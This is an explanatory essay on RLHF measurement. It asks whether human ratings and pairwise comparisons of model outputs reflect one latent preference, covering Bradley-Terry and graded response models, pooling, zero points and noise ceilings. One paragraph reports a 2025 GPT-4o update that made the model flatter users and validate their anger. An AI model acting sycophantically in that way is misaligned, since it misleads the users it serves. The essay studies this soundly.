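# Do rating scales and pairwise comparisons measure the same human preference?

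## Two ways of asking people which AI output is better

Developers of AI models collect human judgments of model outputs to train new versions and to decide which of two models is better. These judgments come in two main formats. In a rating, a person scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, or gives it a thumbs up or down. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Developers collect many of these judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that use human judgments in place of a goal that nobody can write as a formula.

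Developers often treat ratings and comparisons as measures of the same hidden quantity, roughly how good an output is, so they mix the two kinds of data or convert one into the other. Whether this is justified depends on whether the two methods do measure the same thing.

### One prompt, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that such positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

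Now suppose a rater sees the same two answers one at a time and scores each from 1 to 7. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a task of this kind, in which annotators scored each response for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and also used their own subjective judgment. In an invented example, a rater might give the Zuma answer a 2, since Zuma left office in 2018, and the Ramaphosa answer a 6, with a point off for the padding. The paper also used a comparison task, in which the annotator sees both responses and records "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". Here the annotator would choose the Ramaphosa answer, which also has the higher score, so the two formats agree.

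The ratings and the choice still carry different information. The ratings show a gap of four points and indicate that the winner is good in its own right. The choice records neither fact, because picking the less bad of two wrong answers produces the same record as picking the better of two excellent ones. But a seven-step scale is coarse, so a rater can give two sound answers a 6 and still prefer one when asked directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) mentions the same possibility for its dataset's five-point scale, where two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness although one is preferable.

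Some comparison forms also record how much better the winner is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, shows forms on which annotators choose one of five steps from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An early version had eight steps and no middle, which ruled out ties, and its designers then reduced the answers to a plain win or loss for training. Although annotators record a number on such a form, it is still a comparison because the number describes a pair of outputs. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply is a rating on a two-step scale because it concerns only one output.

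### How a reward model learns from each format

Training involves far more outputs than people could read, so developers first train a second model, called the reward model, to predict how people would judge them. They usually build it by replacing a language model's final layer with a small component that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. They then adjust the main model so that its answers get higher values of r, normally with a penalty for changing too much from its original version. A simpler way to use the reward model is to sample several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest r.

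With ratings, the usual method is regression: make the model's number match the human's number. Bansal and colleagues first rescale each rating to a target s between 0 and 1. They pass the model's output through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the same range. The loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = (σ(r(x, y)) − s)²

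or in words, the squared distance between the predicted score and the score the person gave. A 6 on the 1–7 scale becomes 5/6, about 0.83. If the model outputs r = 1, the sigmoid turns it into 0.73, the prediction is off by 0.10, and the loss is about 0.01. Other teams skip the sigmoid and fit the rating directly. Either way the loss takes the steps of the scale at face value, so that going from 2 to 3 counts for as much as going from 6 to 7, although raters may not place their thresholds (the levels of quality at which they move up a category) at even distances.

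With comparisons there is no number to match. Developers instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. The chance that a person chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their values:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Equal values give a chance of one half. A difference of 2 gives 88%. The loss for one recorded choice is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

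which in words is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. If the model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two values apart in the right direction. Bansal and colleagues drop the ties, since this loss has no way to use them.

Adding 10 to every r does not change the results of these formulas, because the 10 cancels in the difference. Comparisons alone therefore do not determine the zero point of the scale. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging such a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, by its calibration and by the behaviour it leads to, and not reading its raw score as an absolute amount of usefulness.

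Bradley–Terry is the default in the field. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that regression has been studied less, though regression models have at times led RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Both methods produce a function that takes in text and returns one number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) presents the two losses side by side for the same kind of reward function, which makes it easy to add them together and train one model on both ratings and comparisons.

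### Value, noise and bias

The latent value, written θ, is the hidden quantity behind the answers. A rating of 6 or a choice of A over B is evidence about θ, and the reward model's r is an estimate of it, just as an exam mark is an estimate of what a student knows.

Evidence can contain random error or bias. With random error, the same rater may give the same answer a 6 on Monday and a 5 on Thursday for no reason connected with the answer. Psychologists define a person's true score as the average they would get if they could repeat the measurement endlessly with the same instrument, wiping the person's memory each time. Random errors cancel in that average, but any bias in the instrument remains, as the online psychometrics chapter *Reliability* points out. Comparisons contain random error too, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for it. When two answers differ by 0.5 on the model's scale,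 it predicts that people will pick the worse one 38% of the time.

Bias is systematic error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two plausible examples from preference data: an annotator prefers a longer response because it looks more helpful, or rewards confidence when the answer is wrong. Collecting more ratings from annotators who favor length will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. The same text notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. This isn't obviously error, because they may want different things from the answer, in which case each has their own θ.

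Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if one repeated the measurement:

reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + random-error variance)

If true scores across a set of answers have a variance of 3 and random error adds a variance of 1, reliability is 0.75. Reliability doesn't reveal bias, because a consistent preference for longer answers can raise it just as consistent good judgment can. It also depends on the procedure and score scale used. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, moving from one score scale to another can change the results markedly, especially when the conversion is nonlinear. A reliability figure for 1–7 ratings therefore doesn't carry over to pairwise comparisons of the same outputs.

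Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of the pairs that people judged. That figure alone doesn't show whether the formats measure different preferences, because two noisy formats can disagree often while measuring the same θ. A low rate wouldn't show that they measure the same one either, since two very reliable formats can agree on most pairs and still disagree on every long answer.

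### The argument for pooling

Pooling, which means estimating one set of latent values from ratings and comparisons together, is attractive because the two formats have different strengths. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings as quick to give and plentiful, but people use the scale inconsistently, and ratings can saturate, with so many good items getting the top score that nobody can tell them apart. People supply fewer comparisons because each one requires attention to two items, but comparisons separate the items at the top. Fageot and colleagues find that most published studies comparing the two formats favour comparisons, but they consider discarding the ratings a missed opportunity.

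Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supplied a general recipe for combining feedback. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes from some set of options, with higher-reward options exponentially more likely. Each answer is then evidence about the same reward. If the answers are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

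P(all answers | θ) = P(ratings | θ) × P(comparisons | θ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the formal licence for adding a rating loss to a comparison loss. (Squared error corresponds to assuming bell-shaped noise around each rating, so the proper weight on the rating loss depends on how noisy the ratings are.)

The recipe is sound if its inputs are. Applied to ratings and comparisons, the argument needs four premises.

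1. Both formats respond to one latent value. If people rate answers for how pleasant they are to read but choose between them on correctness, there are two latent values, and a pooled estimate is a blend that no rater expressed.

2. Raters map that value onto the scale in a common way, or in ways that an analyst can estimate and correct. One person's 5 may be another's 6. The mapping can also move with expectations. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how it did relative to what they expected, so they model a reward as a choice of the robot's actual behaviour over the expected one. A thumbs-up for a weak chatbot and a thumbs-up for a strong one might then stand for quite different values of θ.

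3. Seeing two outputs together does not change what the rater values in either of them. The second answer may reveal an omission in the first, which is harmless if it only helps the rater see θ more clearly. It is a problem if the pairing makes some trait count for more than it would have counted alone.

4. These relations hold across raters and across kinds of output. A correction that an analyst fits to casual chat judged by one group of annotators may fail for computer code, or for another group.

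If all four hold, the two datasets are evidence about the same set of values, and a suitably weighted estimate from both is more precise than an estimate from either alone.

Pairwise comparisons, like ratings, can mismeasure preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only differences in that number matter, and judgments of different pairs are independent, with no effects of who the annotator is. It says that practice often violates these assumptions. Ratings and comparisons can also influence each other. Wang and colleagues had annotators score both responses and then state a preference in the same task, so the scores probably influenced their choices. Such carry-over can make the two measures look like more independent evidence than they are.

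How much a false premise hurts depends on how much data there is. Suppose ratings and comparisons each give an estimate of some θ with random-error variance v, their errors are independent, and the ratings also carry a bias b. The expected squared error is v for comparisons alone. Averaging the two estimates halves both the variance and the bias, so the expected squared error becomes v/2 + b²/4, which is lower than v if b² is less than 2v. With few judgments, v is large, so averaging helps even when the ratings are rather biased. As the data grow, v shrinks towards zero, and so does the largest bias at which an equal-weight average still helps. Checking the premises therefore matters more for large developers, who have records of a great many clicks, than for small projects.

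### Who needs the answer

Anyone who trains on a mixture depends on these premises, even if they don't think of it as a mixture. A common recipe, which Lambert describes for the dataset UltraFeedback and its descendants, takes several rated answers to one prompt, pairs the highest-rated with a random lower-rated one, and trains on the pair with a method built for comparisons. This assumes that the rater would have made the same choice if shown the two answers side by side. Wang and colleagues tried conversions of this sort in early experiments and got mediocre reward models. They suspect that scoring answers one at a time gives annotators different expectations from ranking them.

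In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began rolling it back within days. OpenAI explained that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This is weak evidence about ratings as a format, because the update changed several things at once and users clicking a thumb mid-conversation differ from instructed annotators in many ways besides the format. It does show that a developer can add a rating signal that is often useful and get a worse model.

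The question also arises for people who don't mix the two formats in training data but evaluate across them. Before a release, OpenAI runs tests on small groups of users and considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns together, so somebody has to decide what to do when these disagree. RewardBench scores a reward model by how often it ranks the better of two answers first, regardless of its training data. If people favor something in comparisons that they ignore when rating, a regression model trained on ratings will lose points on RewardBench even if it predicts ratings perfectly.

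## What it means for two formats to measure the same thing

Ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, in the strict sense, if one set of latent values can explain the answers in both formats. Each output then has a single latent value, θ, and any difference between its ratings and its comparison results comes from how people turn θ into an answer. Testing this requires an equation for each format that relates θ to the answers, with the same θ in both.

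### One value, two equations

For comparisons the Bradley–Terry model will do, with one addition:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(θA − θB))

The number β describes how consistently people choose the output with the higher value. When β is large, they nearly always pick it, even if the gap is small. When β is close to zero, they choose almost at random.

For ratings, a standard choice is the graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. It treats a rating scale as a line cut into segments. On a 1–7 scale the cuts are six thresholds, τ1 to τ6, in increasing order. The rater forms an impression of the output, equal to θ plus random noise, and gives a score of k if the impression falls between thresholds k − 1 and k. A score of 1 covers everything below τ1, and a 7 everything above τ6. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

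P(rating above k) = σ(α(θ − τk))

and the chance of a score of exactly k is P(rating above k − 1) minus P(rating above k). The number α does for ratings what β does for comparisons. Nothing forces the thresholds to lie at even distances, so the model drops regression's assumption of equal steps.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, fits this model to scores that several language models gave to the same texts, with a separate α and separate thresholds for each judge. A judge whose scores hardly change with θ gets an α near zero and has little influence on the estimates. The same raw score can also imply a higher θ when it comes from a severe judge than from a lenient one. Human raters also differ in their thresholds.

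Both equations have a precursor in the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. It assumes that each item produces a momentary impression, normally distributed around the item's scale value, and that people choose the item with the stronger impression. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025) compares Thurstone's formula, which uses the normal curve, with Bradley–Terry, which uses the logistic curve. The two curves are so similar that, once their units match, a gap that gives A 65% of the choices under one gives it about 64% under the other.

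Thurstone also had a model for sorting items into ordered categories, which amounts to rating them. *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) states the assumptions of both models as axioms. Each model gives every item a normal distribution whose mean is the item's scale value. But the two sets of axioms are separate, and none of them requires an item to have the same mean in sorting as in comparison. Anyone who pools the two kinds of data adds that requirement, which does not constrain α, β or the thresholds.

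### How one value can produce a tie and a preference

Suppose θA = 1.0, θB = 0.4 and β = 1. People then choose A with probability σ(0.6), or about 65% of the time. Without noise, a rater whose thresholds lie at −4.5, −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 gives both outputs a 5, because both values fall between 0 and 1.5. The ratings are equal but the comparisons favour A, even though each output has the same value in both formats.

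With noise in the ratings the picture gets messier. If α = 1, the rater gives the two outputs the same score 24% of the time, scores A higher 47% of the time and scores B higher 29% of the time. Let the rater also make one comparison, with independent errors in all three judgments. The choice matches the order of the scores in 41% of cases and contradicts it in 35%, and in the remaining 24% the scores are tied. An analyst who counts ties as disagreement would find that the formats disagree 59% of the time, in an example that has only one θ per output by construction. (That this is close to the 58% in Bansal and colleagues' data is an accident of the numbers chosen here. A wider gap between the outputs, or steadier raters, would give a lower figure.)

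Collecting more ratings would distinguish this from a real difference between the formats. Over many ratings with these thresholds, A would average 5.1 and B 4.7, the same order as in the choices. If B's average stayed above A's however many people rated them, while A kept winning the comparisons, a single θ with common thresholds could not explain both results.

### Order, distance and zero

Two scales can match more or less closely. Let R be an output's value estimated from ratings alone, and C its value estimated from comparisons alone.

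The scales share an order if R always rises when C rises, whatever the shape of the curve. That is enough for choosing the best of several answers. They share relative distances if the curve is a straight line, R = aC + b with a > 0. Then, if the gap between two answers is twice the gap between two others on one scale, it is also twice as large on the other. The scales share a zero point if b is also 0, so an answer that is neither good nor bad scores zero on both.

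Some decisions require knowing more than the order of the options. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. The right choice depends on how much better good is than mediocre, and mediocre than catastrophic. To check whether a model has learned these gaps, the paper correlates the sizes of the true and estimated gaps across many pairs of items. The correlation is near 1 if the estimated gaps are proportional to the true ones, even if the two scales have different units and zero points. Real data seldom come with true values, but the same calculation could compare gaps from ratings with gaps from comparisons.

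Each comparison records only which output won, and papers disagree about whether many comparisons together can show how far apart the outputs are. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) holds that pairwise data identify the order of the latent rewards but not the distances between them. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the values as determined except for one added constant, which would include the distances. The two positions differ in what they assume about error. If people never made mistakes, comparisons would yield only a ranking. Because people make more mistakes when the outputs are close, the frequency of wins carries information about distance. A 65% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 and a 90% win rate to a gap of 2.2, though the formula that converts percentages into gaps has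 to be assumed. If annotators judge each pair only once, no single pair has an observable percentage, so a reward model has to estimate the gaps from patterns across many pairs.

Psychologists argued about this step long before reward models existed. Adams and Messick quote S. S. Stevens, who called the derivation of equal units from an assumed normal curve "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". They replied that data can contradict the assumption. The ratings of one item will always fit a normal curve if the thresholds can go anywhere, but the same thresholds must also work for every other item, and they may not. Comparisons can contradict the Bradley–Terry formula in a similar way. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C 90% of the time, which an analyst can check. But Adams and Messick also showed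 that if the noise can have any shape, and a different shape for each item, every possible set of ratings fits and only the order of the thresholds means anything, so distances always depend on some restriction on the noise.

*Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* directly compared the distances between items that the two formats produced. In one experiment, 144 people chose between the members of every pair from a set of 20 abstract paintings. They also rated each painting from −10 to +10, once before the comparisons and once after. The Bradley–Terry model fitted the choices well, and the average ratings had a nearly linear relationship with the model's values. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variance in the average ratings before the comparisons and 97% after. In a second experiment, with photographs of faces, the figures were 93% and 98%, but the plain Bradley–Terry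 model did not fit the choices, so the researchers added the gender of the face to it.

This is good evidence that the two formats can agree on the relative distances between items. But the evidence comes from averages over large groups, where individual noise and many personal habits of scale use cancel out. For a single annotator judging long chatbot answers, the relationship between ratings and comparisons could be much less regular.

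The scale's unit is also arbitrary. Doubling every θ and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually set β to 1, which makes one unit the gap at which people pick the better output 73% of the time. The unit therefore depends on who is judging. If careful annotators pick A over B 80% of the time and hurried ones 65%, the estimated gap is 1.4 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, even if both see the same difference in quality. Ahn fixes the rating model's unit by giving θ a variance of 1 across the items, so the unit depends on how much those items vary. When Webb and Picinali simulated listening tests with known true scores, they had to fit a curve aligning the estimated scores with the true ones before they could measure the error. Pooling the two formats also requires converting between their units, and a joint model can estimate that conversion from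 outputs that people have judged in both formats.

### Why comparisons cannot show that both answers are bad

A wins 65% of the choices when the two values are 1.0 and 0.4, and also when they are −3.4 and −4.0. The rater with the thresholds above would, without noise, score the first pair 5 and 5 and the second pair 2 and 2. The pairwise results would look the same for both pairs.

Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, credits comparison methods with several advantages over ratings but says they share the problem of not identifying the scale's origin, or zero point. This matters most for studying differences between people, because someone who likes everything on a list and someone who dislikes everything on it can make exactly the same choices. Böckenholt presents three methods that may recover the origin. All of them use nested models, where a researcher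 fits a model and a restricted version of it and checks whether the restriction makes the fit clearly worse. He applies the approach to value judgments.

Choices among the items don't show where zero is on the scale, so any method for locating it needs more data or an assumption. One way is to add an option whose value is defined as zero. For chatbot answers, this option could be "no answer at all". A person who would rather have no answer than either A or B places both below zero. This works only if people judge a missing answer on the same scale as a written one, which is itself an assumption.

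In questionnaires about people, by contrast, the unknown quantity is the respondent's trait, and the items are statements such as "I enjoy parties". *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* shows that choices between statements do generally identify the zero point of the trait scales. The trait usually raises the appeal of one statement more than that of the other, so it does not cancel when the respondent compares them. A result about measuring people with forced choice therefore doesn't automatically apply to measuring outputs.

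Ratings have no natural zero either. Adding 10 to every θ and every threshold leaves all the predicted ratings the same. But ratings do show where an output lies relative to the thresholds, and the thresholds have words attached. If the instructions describe a 3 as "poor" and a 4 as "acceptable", then τ3 marks the border of acceptability, and an analyst can see when two outputs both fall short of it.

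That border can move. About a hundred people in the faces experiment gave ratings both before and after the comparisons, and their average rating rose from −0.38 to 1.47, or from slight dislike to mild liking. The rise was about the same for male and female faces. People may have come to like the faces from seeing them so often, which is how the researchers explain a similar rise for the paintings, or they may have used the scale more generously the second time. We can't tell which from the ratings, because raising every θ has the same effect as lowering every threshold. The comparisons don't help either, because a rise common to all the faces would not have changed any of the choices.

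Without a zero, a reward model trained on comparisons gives developers no score above which an answer is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to supply such a threshold by using labels of good, normal or bad to train the model to score each answer within the matching part of a fixed range. Across four benchmarks, the labels changed average accuracy by less than one point, raising it for one model size and lowering it for three. This is about what one would expect, because such benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, which does not depend on the zero.

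It is less clear whether the level of a pair matters for training. *AIR* (2025) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Pairs whose winner scored 8 or more produced a model that did 9 points better overall than pairs whose winner scored 6 or less, with the gap between the two scores held similar. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a slight effect. It compared 2,000 pairs of good answers with 2,000 pairs of bad ones, and one of its two base models did marginally better with the bad ones. But the two answers in each pair had identical scores, so both sets gave little training signal, and no model won more than 8% of its test comparisons. *AIR*'s test is more informative, though its gain may come simply from training on better winning answers. In both studies, the researchers needed scores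 to sort the pairs.

### One free constant for every prompt

Annotators compare answers to the same prompt. They do not normally judge whether an answer about tax law is better than a poem about the sea. This leaves more open than a single zero point, because one can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt,

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

and every predicted choice stays the same. Fang and colleagues put the general condition in terms of a network in which each comparison links two items. A ranking of all the items requires a network in one piece, and with rewards each prompt forms an island. (On a leaderboard of chatbots the items are the models themselves, which meet each other on many prompts, so a single constant is left over.) With 10,000 prompts and two answers to each there are 20,000 values, and comparisons can determine at most the 10,000 differences. A trained reward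 model will still output some level for each prompt, but *From Approximation to Emergence* calls that level arbitrary.

This does no harm when training a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that if two reward functions differ only by such a c(x), they have the same best policy, meaning the same probability of giving each answer. The best policy multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by exp(r/b), where b is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies all the results for that prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the question more generally. For several kinds of data, it works out which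 features of a reward stay undetermined even with unlimited data, and which of those matter for a given use.

The constants matter when comparing rewards across prompts, for example to find the prompts on which a chatbot does worst, or to block every answer below a fixed score. They also matter when checking whether ratings and comparisons agree. Suppose the answers to one prompt have true values of 2.0 and 1.4, and the answers to a harder prompt have true values of −2.0 and −2.6. A reward model trained on comparisons may give 0.3 and −0.3 in both cases. These rewards match the true gap of 0.6 within each prompt, but their correlation with the true values over all four answers is only 0.15. A researcher who correlated such rewards with ratings across a whole dataset could conclude that the formats measure different things when they differ only in c(x). Using differences within each prompt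 avoids this mistake.

Pooling ratings with comparisons can help estimate each prompt's level, which comparisons alone leave out, because even a few ratings per prompt give some information about it. But the levels in the pooled estimate then come entirely from the ratings, so the comparisons can't correct them if they are wrong.

### Shared values, unequal accuracy and shared errors

Two formats can measure the same θ with different accuracy. If β were 3 instead of 1 in the example above, people would choose A over B 86% of the time instead of 65%. Each choice would then provide more information about θ, but the ratings would be as noisy as before. Webb and Picinali describe direct ratings of sound quality as the noisier format because listeners understand the scale differently. Pooling can account for differences in accuracy by weighting the two formats differently.

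A shared θ also need not be the quantity a developer cares about. Suppose people prefer concise answers whatever their content. Answer A is better than B by 0.4, but B is shorter, which adds 0.7 to its value for them. The latent value behind their judgments is then 0.3 higher for B, and they choose B 57% of the time. If brevity sways them equally when they rate, B also gets the higher average score, so both formats favour the lower-quality answer.

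Checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry can represent a set of choice probabilities exactly when the log odds add up to zero around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A taste for concise answers or familiar formats meets this condition because it gives each answer its own fixed bonus. The fitted reward includes these bonuses, so it ranks two answers in the wrong order whenever the difference in their bonuses outweighs an opposite difference in the reward that people attended to. If the ratings contain the same bonuses, pooling the two formats does not remove them. To find such errors, a developer needs evidence from outside both formats, for example from people who have time to check whether each answer's claims are true.

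## How often ratings and comparisons disagree, and how much of it is noise

Pooling ratings and comparisons assumes first that both reflect one latent value. Bansal and colleagues ran an early, direct test of this. They collected 5,200 instructions from public datasets and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, write five answers to each. GPT-3.5 scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better answer in pairs, which gave about 42,000 pairs with a verdict in both formats. For 500 pairs, the researchers also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Four workers scored each answer, and four compared each pair.

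To set the formats side by side, the researchers turned the scores into verdicts. If A's score was higher, the ratings favoured A, and if the scores were equal, the ratings tied. For the human data they combined the judgments of three of the four workers. The 500 pairs came out as follows, in percent of all pairs:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
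| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: A higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: B higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

People's ratings and pairwise comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. GPT-3.5's disagreed on 58%, and GPT-4's disagreed on 50% in a smaller check. (The paper's introduction swaps the figures for people and GPT-3.5.)

### Most of the disagreement involves a tie

In the table, most of the 60% disagreement between people's ratings and comparisons comes from pairs that were tied in one format but had a winner in the other. These made up 45.0% of all pairs, while the two formats gave opposite winners on only 14.2%. For GPT-3.5, the corresponding figures were 49.1% and 8.9%.

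Several features of the study affect the number of ties. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left only a few scores to separate many of the pairs. The comparison form labelled its middle option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", but the rating form had no such warning against giving two answers the same score. To measure agreement between people, the researchers averaged three people's scores and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same for the table, scores of 5, 5 and 6 for one answer and 4, 5 and 5 for another would both become 5, creating a tie. GPT-3.5 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its pick changed, so some of its ties in comparisons reflect inconsistent choices.

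How ties are counted can change the results of other studies just as much. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank long research reports written by AI systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. A footnote gives a figure of 82.9% if pairs earn half credit when one expert chose a tie and the other had a preference. Even if every disagreement were of this kind, half credit would raise 55.0% only to 77.5%, so the higher figure must come from a more generous rule. Under either rule, the measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are counted.

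Raw agreement also needs a baseline, because two unrelated sets of verdicts will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the ratings and comparisons in the table were unrelated but kept their overall shares of ties and wins, they would match on 0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 33% of pairs. They actually match on 40.6%, so kappa is (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11. For GPT-3.5, kappa is 0.06.

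These values are very low, but this version of kappa counts a tie in one format and a win in the other as just as much a disagreement as opposite winners. Among the 41.5% of human pairs where both formats had a winner, the winners matched 66% of the time, and kappa rises to 0.32. So ties explain most, but not all, of the headline figure.

### Two formats, and probably two groups of people

Of the 26 workers who took part, 13 gave ratings and 13 made comparisons. This implies that nobody did both, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. The two groups were also separate in a follow-up where workers explained their answers. So the table of human results compares two groups of people as well as two formats, and some of the disagreement may be ordinary disagreement between people.

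Workers using the same format also disagreed often. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one held-out worker's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time. By this measure, ratings from one group predicted the comparisons about as well as another worker's comparisons did.

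That striking coincidence can't show that the format makes no difference. The 63.1% comes from two panels of three, and two panels should agree more often than one person and a panel, because some individual error cancels out. The half-credit rule is also lenient enough that unrelated verdicts with the same shares of ties would score 56%, so the two formats scored only seven points above chance.

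The ratings were noisy too. On average, one worker's score for an answer differed by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others. That difference is nearly as large as the average gap between two answers that the panel rated differently, which was 1.3 to 1.6 points.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the human analysis with different random selections of three workers, and the inconsistency rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. The overall rate is stable, but it would also be stable if the individual inconsistencies were random, as long as there were enough of them.

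In another of the paper's tests, either people or a model (the paper doesn't specify which) scored both answers from 1 to 7 while seeing them side by side. The verdicts from these scores differed from those of the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, as often as comparisons did. The separate ratings used the same scale, so disagreement can be this high without a change of scale or a forced choice. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. But they didn't repeat the separate ratings, which would have shown how much the verdicts vary when the task stays the same.

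### How much agreement noise allows

Researchers call the highest agreement that noise permits between two sets of judgments the noise ceiling. In a simple model without ties, a rating-based verdict favours the truly better answer with probability p and a comparison does so with probability q. If their errors are independent, the two verdicts agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

because they can be right together or wrong together. If both are right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs. In the decisive part of the human table, the formats agreed 66% of the time, which noise alone would produce if each panel favoured the better answer about 78% of the time.

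One can't observe directly how often people favour the better answer, but asking them twice gives some indication. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. In the simple model that again means being right 80% of the time. (A repeat answer of "about the same" didn't count as agreement, so the rate of actual reversals may be lower than 32%.)

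The researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, and each participant judged answers meant for them. But the sample is small. If the 75 judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 57% to 79%. Only ten people made them, so the true uncertainty is wider.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) also report low agreement between machine translation judges' earlier and later choices when they saw the same pair of translations twice. Repeated ratings vary too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines this variation in the scores that people in the PRISM dataset gave to identical answers. But some scale judgments are quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs much later in reversed order, their scores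 moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality.

The right ceiling on agreement depends on which judgments are being compared. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.41), and the paper treats that rate as a practical upper bound for any model that learns from these labels. This bound is too low, because in the simple model, experts who agree 71.4% of the time are each right about 83% of the time, so a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert on about 83% of pairs. The 71.4% figure is a suitable ceiling when comparing two single, equally noisy judgments. The ceiling is higher if one of the judgments comes from a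 panel, or from a reward model that has averaged over thousands of labels.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

For numerical values the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a similar correction in 1904, known as the correction for attenuation. Suppose a researcher estimates the value of each answer once from ratings and once from comparisons, and the two sets of estimates correlate at 0.56. Random errors that are independent of each other don't make the two sets rise and fall together, but they do widen the spread of each set, which lowers the correlation. To undo this, one divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

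corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of comparisons)

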